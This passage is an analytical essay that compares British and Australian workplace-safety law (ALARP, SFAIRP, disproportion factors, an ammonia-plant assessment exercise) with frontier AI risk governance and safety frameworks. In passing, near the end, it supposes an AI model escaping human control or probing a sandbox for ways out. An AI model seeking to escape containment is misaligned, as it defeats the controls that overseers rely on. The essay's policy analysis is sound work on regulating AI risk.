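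The disproportion factor adds to the difficulty because it is supposed to rise with the initial risk. HSE admitted in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its now-withdrawn guidance for major chemical sites, that it was unclear how the factor should change between its lower and upper limits. An analyst who thinks p is low may therefore also choose a low factor. With a factor of 2, the developer could refuse the safeguard unless p was at least 1 in 200.

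HSE's precautionary procedure avoids all this by assuming that the accident will happen. Then p is 1, the safeguard averts 500 deaths on average, and the developer clearly has to adopt it. But it would also have to adopt a safeguard that cost £10 billion, a thousand times as much, and it would have to adopt the original one even if the accident would kill only one person. The assumption justifies doing something but sets no sensible limit on how much. ILGRA's requirement of proportionality is meant to set that limit, but proportionality is hard to judge without some idea of how likely the accident is.

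### Capability thresholds in place of risk estimates

AI developers mostly base their decisions on what a model can do rather than how much risk it poses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two approaches. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers extra safeguards.

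A developer can test a model for a dangerous ability before releasing it, but the risk of an attack also depends on factors such as how many people want to carry one out, their resources and how well society has prepared. Companies know more about their models, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because they concern the harm itself, but judge AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. As a compromise, they recommend that the developer set an acceptable level of risk, map the routes by which a model could cause harm, and then work out what level of capability would push the risk above the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer makes most of its day-to-day decisions by testing whether a model has reached it.

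This arrangement moves the uncertain estimate to an earlier stage but does not remove it. If the developer misjudges how much an ability adds to the chance of an attack, it will put the threshold in the wrong place, and even excellent tests of the model will not reveal the mistake. Koessler and colleagues therefore say the estimate should only inform where the threshold goes, alongside expert judgement and established principles of safe design.

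Choosing the acceptable level is also difficult. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries and countries, where the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, such an accident was acceptable at 1 in a million and unacceptable at 1 in 10,000. By those limits, the invented accident would be acceptable at the lowest estimate of p and unacceptable at the highest, so a fixed limit would not settle the case either.

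Ziosi and colleagues found that by April 2026 developers had made little progress toward measuring risk directly and still mostly used capabilities as a stand-in. A capability threshold shows that a harm is possible but often leaves out outside conditions that affect how likely it is. This makes a particular safeguard harder to justify, because nobody has tied it to a concrete accident.

The companies also apply their thresholds differently. Some stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds with stricter safeguards at each step. Many leave out the safety margin that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for. The margin is meant to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that users get around.

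Capability thresholds resemble the part of HSE's diagram where the likelihood is uncertain and the assessor concentrates on consequences. But a developer that relies on thresholds alone has no reason to add safeguards to a model that tests just below a threshold, whereas ALARP would still require it to adopt any further measure that was reasonably practicable.

Many developers also measure only the risk that a new model adds to a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total risk could grow unnoticed while each model adds only a little. HSE's tolerability bands, by contrast, apply to the whole risk a person faces from an activity.

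### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Some critics think developers should publish estimates even if they are poor. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dating from 2023 to 2025. They found that none of the five said how much residual risk it would accept or how it would estimate that risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the review, but the three writers speak only for themselves.

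Collman and colleagues want developers to put probabilities on their beliefs, including the chance that they have missed a danger altogether, where others can criticise them. They object in particular that Anthropic recognised the danger of highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because it did not understand it well enough. They think a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have justified the omission, but a lack of understanding did not. Similarly, HSE's policy is not to accept scientific uncertainty as a reason for inaction.

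Koessler and colleagues worry more about how companies would use the numbers. A company that must stay below a risk threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty is large enough for it to find one that looks plausible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and ask different people about different steps. One person might estimate how much a model helps someone acquire a biological agent, and another how much it helps them release the agent, so that neither controls the final figure.

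The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Koessler and colleagues also encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, and Collman and colleagues want the numbers published partly because they expect critics to attack them. Critics can at least dispute a published estimate of 1 in a million. But treating that estimate as settled in the ALARP formula would excuse the developer from buying the safeguard in the example.

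Researchers have begun to estimate risk more systematically. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method published by Murray and colleagues in 2025. The analyst picks a representative scenario, such as criminals using AI to send convincing emails and install ransomware at small companies. The analyst breaks the attack into steps, estimates how often each would succeed without AI, and uses a model's test scores to judge how much AI would help. Combining these estimates gives an estimate of the overall risk. Researchers have applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

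Breaking an attack into steps could considerably narrow the range of estimates. Suppose an attack has five steps and the analyst's estimate for each is typically wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the overall estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 12, a great improvement on a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. But if the errors are all in the same direction, the overall estimate is wrong by a factor of 243. This could easily happen if the analyst has misjudged one ability that matters at every step.

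The method is also better suited to some harms than others. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts have a record of how often they succeed without AI, but they have no such record for models escaping human control. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single number can hide this difference and imply more precision than the evidence supports. Publishing a range and the assumptions behind it would partly address that objection.

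### Who chooses the scenario

HSE describes its approach as inherently precautionary, and the policy addresses one common criticism of ALARP. A regulator that follows it can act without a reliable probability, and need not accept a developer's claim that a danger is too speculative to consider.

But this is the regulator's policy, and it may not bind developers. HSE wrote *Reducing risks, protecting people* to explain its own decisions and said that it was not guidance for duty holders. ILGRA was advising government departments. There is a separate dispute about whether the legal duty itself requires precaution.

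It is also unclear when the policy applies. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the evidence behind new UK regulations, still used ILGRA's guidance in 2020 but interpreted it narrowly. In its view, officials must show that they are unlikely to be able to assess the risk adequately, not just that the evidence is weak. On that reading, a developer with an elaborate risk model could argue that precaution was unnecessary because the risk could be assessed, even if the model's results were very uncertain.

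A better test, which ILGRA's own wording supports, is whether the assessment is reliable enough to inform a decision. In the invented example, the estimates are good enough to justify requiring a £5,000 safeguard but too uncertain to decide on a £10 million one. Precaution would then apply only to the expensive safeguard.

Once the policy applies, the assessor has a lot of freedom. ILGRA acknowledges that its conditions are "inevitably judgmental" and that choosing scenarios also takes judgement. In *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, the OECD likewise calls precaution a flexible principle rather than a prescribed formula. For the invented accident, the most likely scenario is that nothing happens, which would justify spending nothing, while the worst case would justify spending billions. Both belong in the range of scenarios ILGRA recommends,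 so an assessor could follow the guidance faithfully and reach either result by giving one scenario more weight.

ILGRA's main protection against this is that assessors should publish their scenarios, the assumptions behind them and their reasons for invoking the principle. Critics can then see where the outcome depended on a judgement, although they may be unable to show that the judgement was wrong.

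Regulators can also limit the choice of assumptions in advance. HSE's conventions for assessing a nuclear site use imaginary people who would receive the highest realistically conceivable doses, such as a child who never leaves the nearest house, or someone who stays at the most exposed spot throughout a release of radioactive material in the worst weather. An operator therefore cannot easily make the risk look small by assuming that the neighbours will be away. A regulator could set similar conventions for AI, for example by fixing how much skill and time an attacker is assumed to have.

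Such conventions are easier to write for radiation, because physicists understand how a dose harms the body and only the exposure is uncertain. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a model's abilities lead to deaths. Still, an agreed scenario would be harder for a company to adjust in its favour than a private estimate of p, and it would let outsiders compare different developers' safeguards.

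## Vague terms and inconsistent verdicts

Two competent assessors can agree on how likely an accident is, how many people it would kill and what a safeguard would cost, and still disagree about whether the law requires the safeguard. "Reasonably practicable" has no fixed numerical meaning, so each assessor has to supply one. Some safety researchers regard this as a defect in the test that even perfect data would not fix.

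Melchers, a structural engineer, argued in *On the ALARP approach to risk management* (2001) that words such as "low" and "reasonably" are open to interpretation, and that a company and its regulator may end up negotiating what they mean. Melchers therefore questioned how open the process is and whether it is morally sound. People who live near a plant bear much of the risk but may have no part in the negotiation and no way to check the result.

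Defenders of ALARP accept much of this description. Rimington, McQuaid and Trbojevic (2003), in *Application of Risk Based Strategies to Workers Health and Safety Protection*, a report for the Dutch government, call the problem "indeterminacy" and say ALARP decisions may depend on "discussion and agreement between consenting and mutually respecting parties". On openness, they reply that the regulator must submit its judgements to peer review, and that outsiders who sit on its advisory committees usually adapt readily to weighing cost against risk. They admit that the procedure can be hard to justify to the public where outsiders have no such role. Rimington had previously run HSE, so he is partly defending his former organisation.

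The law leaves an assessor to decide at least four things: the disproportion factor, the value of a life, how to group safeguards, and where to draw the system's boundary.

### The disproportion factor

The valve in the opening example had a benefit of £36,000. Suppose it costs £200,000. If the disproportion factor is 3, the plant is required to spend at most £108,000, so it can leave the valve out. A factor of 10 raises that limit to £360,000, and the plant must buy it. The verdict changes at a factor of about 5.6.

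Both factors fall within the regulators' rules of thumb. According to slides from a UKOPA (2006) meeting, the factor is rarely above about 30. A factor of 30 would raise the ceiling for the valve to £1.08 million.

Assessors can also agree on the factor at both ends of the scale but disagree about the middle, which HSE's guidance left to professional judgement. Suppose two assessors use a factor of 2 at the bottom and 10 at the top, and a worker at the plant faces a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. The first assessor increases the factor in a straight line as the risk rises, gets about 2.8, and excuses the plant from fitting the valve. The second increases it by an equal step for every tenfold rise in risk, gets about 7.3, and requires the valve.

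Economists have a more basic objection, which applies to any factor above 1. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) point out in *ALARP* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports a safety improvement only if it costs no more than it is worth, whereas some regulators read ALARP as requiring improvements that cost substantially more. They call the conflict "apparent" and set out to resolve it. At £200,000, the valve costs about £11 million per death averted, and £11 million spent elsewhere might avert several deaths. According to Rimington and colleagues, government experts made this complaint about railway spending. The complaint is weaker when applied to a private company, because a company that leaves out a valve is unlikely to spend the savings on road safety.

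Rimington and colleagues give two reasons for a large factor near the limit. High risks are more urgent, and because the estimates are uncertain, a risk that appears just below the limit may be above it. The second reason suggests a larger factor for frontier AI than for a chemical plant, since risk estimates for frontier AI are worse.

The issue remains when an assessor relies on judgement instead of arithmetic. In *ALARP and CBA all in the same game*, Ale, Hartford and Slater (2015) observe that ALARP, as HSE presents it, and monetary cost-benefit analysis seem to occupy opposite extremes, with ALARP at the qualitative and holistic end. Their title nonetheless places both in the same game, and the valve example supports this. Anyone who accepts the estimates and excuses the plant has in effect used a factor below 5.6, whether or not they wrote one down. HSE's refusal to rely on cost-benefit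 analysis alone may produce wiser decisions, but it makes it harder for an outsider to see why two decisions differ.

### The value of a life

The standard value for preventing a death has more than doubled since 2001, and even a routine update can change a verdict. With a disproportion factor of 5 and a value of £2 million, the plant has to spend up to £180,000, so it can refuse the £200,000 valve. At £2.5 million, the limit rises to £225,000 and the plant must buy the valve.

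Adjustments for the kind of death are more contentious. Rimington and colleagues report that HSE's nuclear inspectors doubled the value for deaths from radiation or cancer because they presumed that people particularly dread them. Railtrack, which then owned Britain's railway tracks, proposed multiplying the value by 2.8 for large rail accidents. HSE agreed that some premium was justified, because passengers have no control over such accidents and the wider costs are high, but it declined to name a figure. Its later guidance for chemical sites noted that recent research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to accidents merely because they kill many people at once.

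The worst accidents people fear from AI would kill many people who had no control over the risk, so an assessor could argue for a premium. But HSE also expects the disproportion factor to rise with the severity of a major accident, so an assessor who raises both the value and the factor may be counting the same public aversion twice.

Disagreement about the value does not always matter. In 1994, Railtrack used its higher figure to argue against installing automatic signalling across the whole network. HSE did not accept the figure, but it agreed that even a much higher one would not have justified the expense with the technology of the time. It then asked Railtrack to make separate arguments for new track and for higher-risk areas.

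### Bundling and splitting measures

HSE's request changed the scope of the measure being assessed. Signalling that is too expensive for a whole network may still be worth installing on its most dangerous lines. After two major accidents, a public inquiry recommended installing the signalling on all high-speed lines by set dates.

How an assessor groups measures can change the result in either direction. Suppose the factor is 3 throughout, and the plant is also considering a £10,000 alarm with a benefit of £30,000. Suppose too that an AI developer is considering a £300,000 monitoring tool with a benefit of £30,000 against each of four hazards.

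| What the assessor considers | Cost | Most the duty holder must spend | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | £10,000 | £90,000 | Yes |
| Valve alone | £200,000 | £108,000 | No |
| Alarm and valve as one package | £210,000 | £198,000 | No |
| Monitoring tool, against one hazard | £300,000 | £90,000 | No |
| Monitoring tool, against all four hazards | £300,000 | £360,000 | Yes |

The plant avoids buying a cheap and effective alarm by presenting it and the valve as a package. If the alarm's benefit were £40,000, the package would pass, and the plant would have to buy the valve, which it could have refused if the two were assessed separately.

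The monitoring tool has the opposite problem. A developer that considered its hazards one at a time would reject the tool four times. *Interpreting ALARP* (Menon, Bloomfield and Clement, 2013) gives a similar example from software. Tools that check a program for faults without running it may cost too much for a single system but be worth buying for several.

Regulators have rules against the most obvious tricks. HSE wants duty holders to compare every option and combination of options against the same starting point. Rimington and colleagues reproduce a checklist for nuclear inspectors, who should check whether the operator has considered adopting part of a measure and look out for "deluxe measures" that inflate the cost. If the cost of a temporary shutdown rules a measure out, the operator should consider doing the work later or in phases. An inspector who follows this checklist would ask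 the plant's operator to price the alarm separately.

The rules help less when safeguards overlap. If the alarm and the valve would each halve the chance of the same accident, the first one installed removes half the original risk and the second only a quarter. The second may fail the test, although it would have passed if the plant had considered it first.

### Where the system ends

Menon and colleagues examined real safety cases from several industries and found a common argument that the whole system is ALARP because the risk from each hazard is ALARP. The cases typically included no justification for that step. It can fail because a measure against one hazard may worsen another, as when a precaution against fire on a submarine increases the risk of drowning. Two hazards may also share a cause, or several safeguards may rely on the same operator, who cannot attend to them all if they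 are needed at once.

The last problem could easily arise with AI. Suppose one person supervises five AI agents, and the safety argument for each agent depends on that person stepping in when something goes wrong. Each argument may be sound by itself, but if three agents fail in the same minute, the supervisor will not be able to help them all.

The choice of boundary can also reverse a verdict. Menon and colleagues describe a military system with separate teams responsible for training and operations. Realistic training is more dangerous for trainees but makes later operations safer. An assessor who considers only the training would find that its risk is not ALARP, because the trainers could reduce it by exercising only in daylight, while one who considers both training and operations could approve the realistic training. Buyers of complex military equipment often ask each supplier to justify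 only its own part. Suppliers may then reduce their own risks by increasing someone else's, and nobody calculates the total risk.

A duty holder is supposed to subtract any risk it moves to other people, but HSE limits this to risks the duty holder controls. A developer that passed a risk on to the companies using its model might therefore be able to leave that risk out, even if the public was no safer.

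Some apparent inconsistency is harmless. In the mathematical version of ALARP that Menon and colleagues propose, a design passes unless a known alternative is safer and either costs less or reduces risk by more than an agreed amount per extra pound. Several designs can pass at once, such as one that slightly reduces the risk to everybody and another that greatly reduces the risk to the most exposed group. There is little existing guidance on how to choose between them, so two assessors could recommend different designs and both be right.

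### Seven assessments of one ammonia plant

The assessors discussed so far have agreed on the facts. The European ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001) tested whether experts who study the same plant agree on them. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

Seven experienced teams, including one from HSE, analysed an ammonia store that supplied a fertiliser factory. The store had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and equipment for unloading ships and lorries. The teams received the same documents, could visit the site and question its staff, and agreed on some common assumptions. Each team first identified hazards in its own way, then estimated the risks, including those of 11 accidents that every team was to assess. Six teams estimated probabilities,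 while the seventh counted how many independent failures would have to coincide to cause each accident.

| Estimate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that the lorry unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 480 |
| Yearly chance that a pressurised tank ruptures | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 77,000 |
| Distance at which gas from that rupture could kill 1% of people | 570 m | 3,800 m |
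| Average radius within which the yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| Deaths in an accident expected once in 100,000 years | 20 | 2,000 |

The teams did not decide whether the risks were ALARP, but their estimates would have led to different decisions. If the risk zones are treated as circles, one team's results put the yearly risk to someone living 1 km from the plant above 1 in 100,000, a level at which HSE expects a search for further measures. Two other teams' results put it below 1 in a million, where HSE would seldom press for more.

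The estimates for the unloading arm differ by a factor of about 14,000. Suppose a safeguard would prevent that failure completely and each failure would kill one person. At £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the plant would have to spend up to £42,000 a year on the safeguard under the highest estimate, but only up to £3 under the lowest. Using a disproportion factor of 3 instead of 10 would change these limits far less, by a factor of about 3.3.

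Much of the disagreement had mundane causes. For a leak from the main supply pipe, one team considered 10 metres of pipe and another 1,000. One team assumed that a different pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, and others that it was always in use. Some teams took different failure rates from the same database. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that differences in how analysts defined the accidents and simplified their inputs were probably the most important source of uncertainty. A regulator can catch such differences if analysts state their assumptions clearly.

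All the teams identified the most important hazards, and the six that estimated probabilities broadly agreed on which accidents were most and least likely. That ranking would help a plant decide which accidents to look at first, but ALARP also requires the plant to decide when to stop reducing risk, and for that it needs an estimate of how large the risk is.

Lauridsen and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between teams. An assessor's stated uncertainty may therefore be a poor guide to how far a second assessor's result would differ. ASSURANCE also left out any detailed analysis of human and managerial failings. Including it would probably have increased the disagreement, which is relevant to AI because much of its risk depends on what people do with it.

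### Disputes within HSE

Rimington and colleagues describe two cases in which experts disagreed over a real decision. In 1992, monitoring at Trawsfynydd nuclear power station in Wales gave ambiguous results about the strength of the pressure vessel. Outside experts called in by HSE thought the safety margins were still easily adequate. HSE's own specialists would allow the station to operate only under conditions that made it uneconomic, and it closed in 1993. Later physical examination showed the outside experts were right.

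The second case had the opposite outcome. A company proposed a gas platform without a separate accommodation module for the crew. Some of HSE's technical assessors thought this design was inherently less safe than the alternative and no longer good practice, and they criticised the company's risk estimates. The inspectors who made the decision also considered the company's management and how long the platform would operate. They accepted the design with conditions, possibly influenced by a deadline, while two assessors continued to object. The dissenters reportedly suggested that HSE had become too close to the industry, which HSE denied. HSE's offshore division later published its internal assessment procedures.

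Two cases do not show how often such disputes occur. Rimington and colleagues say that experts accepted the great majority of the regulator's decisions, and that strong and consistent expert opposition almost always prevailed where an accident could be serious.

### How older industries narrow the range

Most duty holders never have to choose a disproportion factor or value a life, because they can follow relevant good practice. In the remaining cases, institutions limit how much assessors' judgments can differ. HSE commissioned databases that listed possible safety measures and their costs for use by its inspectors of chemical sites. A whole team decided whether a site's risks were ALARP, and managers settled disagreements.

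Offshore oil regulation shows how an open-ended standard can become more specific. After the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, HSE had to accept or reject a safety case for each installation in the North Sea. According to Rimington and colleagues, the oil companies still believed that their equipment was good enough. When HSE made them estimate the risks, they had to accept that workers on some older platforms faced risks far above the tolerable limit, and HSE could then insist on expensive changes such as separate accommodation. Many safety cases failed at first. Companies could still make any argument they wished, but HSE increasingly had to explain what would satisfy it.

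Defenders answer the charge of vagueness by saying that Parliament deliberately left the standard open and that courts routinely apply such standards, as when they decide whether a driver took reasonable care. When the 1974 Act introduced the duty across industry, some companies and inspectors expected the courts to find the duty impossible to apply. Rimington and colleagues say this never proved a significant difficulty.

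That is good evidence that the duty is workable, but weaker evidence that its results are consistent. A court usually considers one set of precautions after something has gone wrong, and doesn't have to say how it would have ruled on a slightly cheaper precaution. Good practice and experienced inspectors probably do more than precedent to keep verdicts consistent.

### How much of this exists for frontier AI

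Frontier AI has the beginnings of good practice. Developers publish safety frameworks but apply their thresholds differently, and some common habits, such as testing models with open internet access, have turned out badly. Under the nuclear inspectors' checklist, an operator must follow the most stringent good practice where several exist. But HSE warns its staff not to enforce a standard merely because a few employers have adopted it. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so it is hard to say whether the strictest company's safeguards are the standard for the others or a voluntary extra.

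Developers can borrow from older fields, especially computer security, which has long experience of restricting access and isolating dangerous programs. Rimington and colleagues use a mining case to show the danger of borrowing carelessly. British coal mines began replacing fixed roof supports with bolts, which had proved very reliable in Australia and the United States. In one or two instances, people overlooked that this record applied only to tunnels with support on both sides. In 1993, at Bilsthorpe Colliery, a huge block of bolted roof fell into a passage that had full support on only one side. Similarly, a sandbox that reliably contains ordinary software may not contain a model that looks for ways out.

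Inspectors may be the hardest part to supply. The UK's AI Security Institute can test frontier models but does not enforce the 1974 Act. HSE, which does, has built its expertise around physical workplaces. HSE faced a similar gap when it took over railway regulation in the early 1990s. When it first demanded safety cases from railway companies in 1993, it did not require them to show that their risks were ALARP, because the industry was already revising its safety rules and HSE lacked the expertise to intervene.

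A regulator could remove some of the inconsistency before it had that expertise. It could publish a single disproportion factor for AI, as UKOPA does for pipelines, and a value for preventing a death. It could also require developers to assess each shared safeguard against every hazard it affects, and it could specify which company must add up the risk when several companies contribute to one product.

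Such rules would not change the underlying estimates. For the invented AI accident, experts' probability estimates ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, a spread almost as wide as the one for the unloading arm. The ammonia teams could trace much of their disagreement to pipe lengths and failure rates, which an engineer can check, but AI assessors may not be able to trace theirs to anything so concrete. Lauridsen and colleagues recommended that any attempt to harmonise risk assessment start with an exercise like theirs. For AI, several teams could independently assess the same model, with the same safeguards and access to the same staff, and then compare their assumptions line by line.

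## Two readings of the duty: risk targets and precaution

Experienced teams' estimates of the chance that one unloading arm would fail differed by a factor of 14,000. One response to such disagreement is to stop basing safety decisions on such estimates, and some engineers argue that the law never required them. They disagree with other engineers about what "reasonably practicable" requires.

On the target-risk reading, a duty holder estimates the risk from a hazard and adds safeguards until the estimate falls below a level it has chosen as tolerable. On the precautionary reading, the duty holder starts from the worst credible outcomes and lists every available control, even if it estimates the risk to be low. It then adopts each control unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

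Cranenburgh, who edited a reference page for the professional body Engineers Australia, uses "ALARP" to mean working towards a risk target and "SFAIRP" to mean working through the precautions. British regulators reject that distinction.

### Why Robinson and Francis separate the terms

Richard Robinson and Gaye Francis run R2A, an Australian consultancy that advises organisations on their safety duties. In *SFAIRP vs ALARP*, an episode of their podcast, they say that ALARP focuses on the hazard and the size of its risk, while SFAIRP focuses on the controls. Robinson admits to once treating risk as a scientific quantity. If it were one, two experts sent to the same site would reach the same answer, but Robinson says they never do.

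They also object to stopping once a safety target is met. In *Breaking SFAIRP down to three parts*, Robinson imagines an aircraft failing at 30,000 feet. The passengers would take no comfort in learning that the airline had met its target level of safety and left out further precautions it thought unnecessary.

Robinson (2006), in *Common Law Safety Cases*, had already called target risk levels "not strictly relevant" in law. On this view, risk matters only for testing whether a precaution is worth taking. The one exception is that a "prohibitively dangerous" activity must stop. Robinson, Perera and Francis apply the same approach to dams, where a failure is very unlikely but could be disastrous.

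The legal support comes mainly from Australian negligence cases. *Compliance vs. Due Diligence* (Procter, 2019), a paper on railway safety, describes two. In *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980), the High Court weighed the size and probability of a risk against the expense, difficulty and inconvenience of dealing with it. In *Turner v South Australia* (1982), Chief Justice Gibbs said that it is generally negligent to leave out an easy and cheap precaution against even a modest foreseeable risk, unless the risk is remote or fanciful. Procter concludes that the courts do not recognise a "tolerable" level of risk.

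The two judgments support a narrower conclusion. *Turner* shows that a small risk does not excuse a company from taking an easy precaution, but does not address expensive ones. *Shirt* explicitly includes probability among the factors to be weighed. The support among engineers is also less independent than it looks, because Procter co-wrote a textbook with Robinson and Francis, and a later edition of that book is the main source for Cranenburgh's page.

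### Section 18 of the model Act

Most Australian states have adopted a model Work Health and Safety Act dating from 2011. Section 18 defines "reasonably practicable" as what a duty holder could reasonably have done at a particular time, after weighing all relevant matters. It lists five:

1. How likely the hazard or risk is to occur.
2. How much harm it might cause.
3. What the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of reducing it.
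4. Which ways of reducing it are available and suitable.
5. The cost of those measures, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Under the section, a company must consider cost last, "after assessing the extent of the risk" and the available measures, so it may not start with a budget and then look for safeguards that fit it. Australia's rail safety law contains a nearly identical list. The Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) explains in *Meaning of duty to ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable* (2021) that the duty holder first works out what it can do, and then does all of it unless doing less is reasonable in the circumstances.

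The section supports Robinson and Francis in one respect, since it does not mention a tolerable level of risk. But likelihood is the first item on the list. They reply that they do consider likelihood when they weigh possible controls, but only after establishing how bad the outcome could be.

Robinson and Francis find support in a prosecution over a fire at an open-cut mine in Victoria, which has its own similar Act. By their account, the judge measured the seriousness of a breach by its potential consequences. That remark concerns how serious a breach was, not whether the company had breached its duty.

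The convictions are better evidence for their view. Four of the five failings that Robinson lists were missing or inadequate precautions: the water supply, cutting vegetation, wetting down the mine face on a very hot day, and the number and expertise of staff available to fight fires. But the fifth was the failure to adequately assess the risk of fire from outside. A company that thinks the duty is only about controls could make the same mistake.

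### The due diligence method

R2A first asks what the client wants to protect, then what could credibly threaten it, and then which of those threats the client is exposed to. Robinson and Francis say in *R2A's Due Diligence Process* that they took this technique from military intelligence.

They then check the list by going through the problem again in a different way. On one recent job they worked task by task, then went through each group of people who might be hurt and found further controls. In Procter's version for railways, the team considers drivers, maintenance workers, passengers and others at every phase from design to decommissioning, then checks particular places such as bridges and junctions. Procter uses records of past accidents to look for gaps in the list rather than to start it, because a team that copies an old project's list will miss whatever that list left out.

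The team next draws a line from each threat to the harm it could cause and marks the controls in the order they would act. It looks first for a way to eliminate the threat, then to prevent the accident, and finally to limit the damage. For a complicated control, R2A draws a separate diagram of everything that has to work for the control to succeed. This can reveal a weak link. On one job, the client's proposed fix would have made almost no difference because it left a shared point of failure in place.

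The duty holder then puts recognised good practice in place, as in Britain. It tests each further control by comparing what the control would add, at its place on the line, with the time, difficulty and expense involved. It must count the control's benefit for every hazard it affects. Procter says this does not require a detailed risk estimate, particularly for rare disasters whose likelihood nobody can estimate reliably.

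Finally, the duty holder needs a way to keep the controls working, such as inspections, refresher training and formal management of changes. Robinson and Francis also want lawyers to review the result, and everyone with some control over the hazard to take part in a workshop.

Robinson and Francis admit that the method sometimes fails. For a court case about rolling blackouts, they tried to draw every scenario but gave up and used probabilities instead. The blackouts trapped people in lifts, stopped trains in tunnels and put out traffic lights, so there were too many routes from cause to harm to draw. A general-purpose AI model may resemble a blackout more than a dam, because it can contribute to harm in many unrelated ways.

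### The regulators' reply

HSE treats SFAIRP and ALARP as one test, and its staff may use the terms interchangeably except in formal legal documents. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, chose SFAIRP for its own guidance because the 1974 Act uses that wording. One of its specialists explains in Rail Technology Magazine's *Risk management for railway engineering* (2017) that a court would judge duty holders on that phrase. This is a good reason to use the Act's wording, but it does not mean that ALARP is a different duty.

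Australian practice is also mixed. ONRSR enforces a duty worded as SFAIRP and agrees with HSE that SFAIRP and ALARP generally call for the same tests. The *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022) from NOPSEMA, the offshore petroleum regulator, explains that Australia's regulations for that industry use ALARP.

The regulators also do not defend the target-risk reading that Robinson and Francis attack. HSE's tolerability bands do not replace the duty, and ONRSR likewise says a risk is not exempt just because it is small. Some engineers habitually stop at the target, but this is not official policy. Procter traces the habit on Australian railways to European technical standards built around tolerable levels of risk. HSE's lighter scrutiny of small risks may also encourage it.

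People disagree about how a duty holder may reject a control. ONRSR expects at least two estimates of the risk, one with the control and one without. For a formal cost-benefit analysis, it suggests valuing a life at A$5 million and starting with the disproportion factors from the Sizewell B inquiry. When the figures are uncertain, it recommends assuming that the duty holder should adopt a control unless there is a compelling case against it.

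Procter warns that an analyst can adjust the disproportion factor or the value assigned to a life until an unwelcome control fails the test, which in effect brings back a tolerable level of risk.

### Doing without prediction

Some British engineers also want to remove risk estimates from the decision. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, a paper for an Institution of Chemical Engineers conference, distinguishes statistics from prediction. Car crashes are common enough for analysts to measure how well seat belts work, but major industrial accidents are so rare that analysts have to borrow data from other events. Most data on leaks, for example, come from small leaks, which have different causes from the large ones that destroy plants. Miller regards the resulting probabilities as guesswork.

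Miller adds that British safety law does not require anyone to quantify risk. The offshore safety case regulations required it until 2005. Miller also cites guides on statistical evidence, written for judges and expert witnesses after several miscarriages of justice, and concludes that complex risk models would be inadmissible in court. That conclusion is less certain, because the guides are not binding and, as Miller acknowledges, no court has tested the use of such models in a major-accident case.

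Miller proposes a "well-reasoned argument" with 11 elements instead of a calculation. The duty holder shows that it has identified the foreseeable hazards and understands their consequences, has removed or reduced the hazards where it can, and has barriers that work and do not share a weakness. It must follow good practice and adopt every control unless the sacrifice would be greatly disproportionate, judged by logic or society's expectations.

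Miller has used such arguments to reject expensive measures as well as to justify safety. One rejected measure was shutting down an offshore gas platform whenever its fire-fighting system failed. The analysis found that the system could not stop a fire from escalating and would produce large amounts of superheated steam. Maintaining it also exposed technicians to the risks of helicopter flights. The finding about escalation is a strong reason against the shutdowns, and it doesn't depend on a probability. The helicopter risk is harder to weigh without one, and Miller concedes elsewhere in the paper that the balance in such trade-offs is unlikely to be known.

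Miller's main example against cost-benefit analysis is the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, which killed 31 people after a train passed a red signal. Automatic train protection had been rejected partly because an earlier analysis put its cost at 3.1 times its benefit. Miller argues that such a ratio is meaningless when the risk estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Lord Cullen's inquiry nevertheless accepted the analysis.

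The analysts may also have made a simpler error by setting the bar for gross disproportion too low. With a disproportion factor of 10, the ordinary ALARP formula would have required the system at their ratio of 3.1. The case therefore may not show that prediction was useless.

Miller also reviews 13 well-known accidents, including Chernobyl and Bhopal, and finds that risk prediction would not have helped to prevent any of them. But the review covers only accidents that happened, so it cannot show how many others risk prediction helped to prevent.

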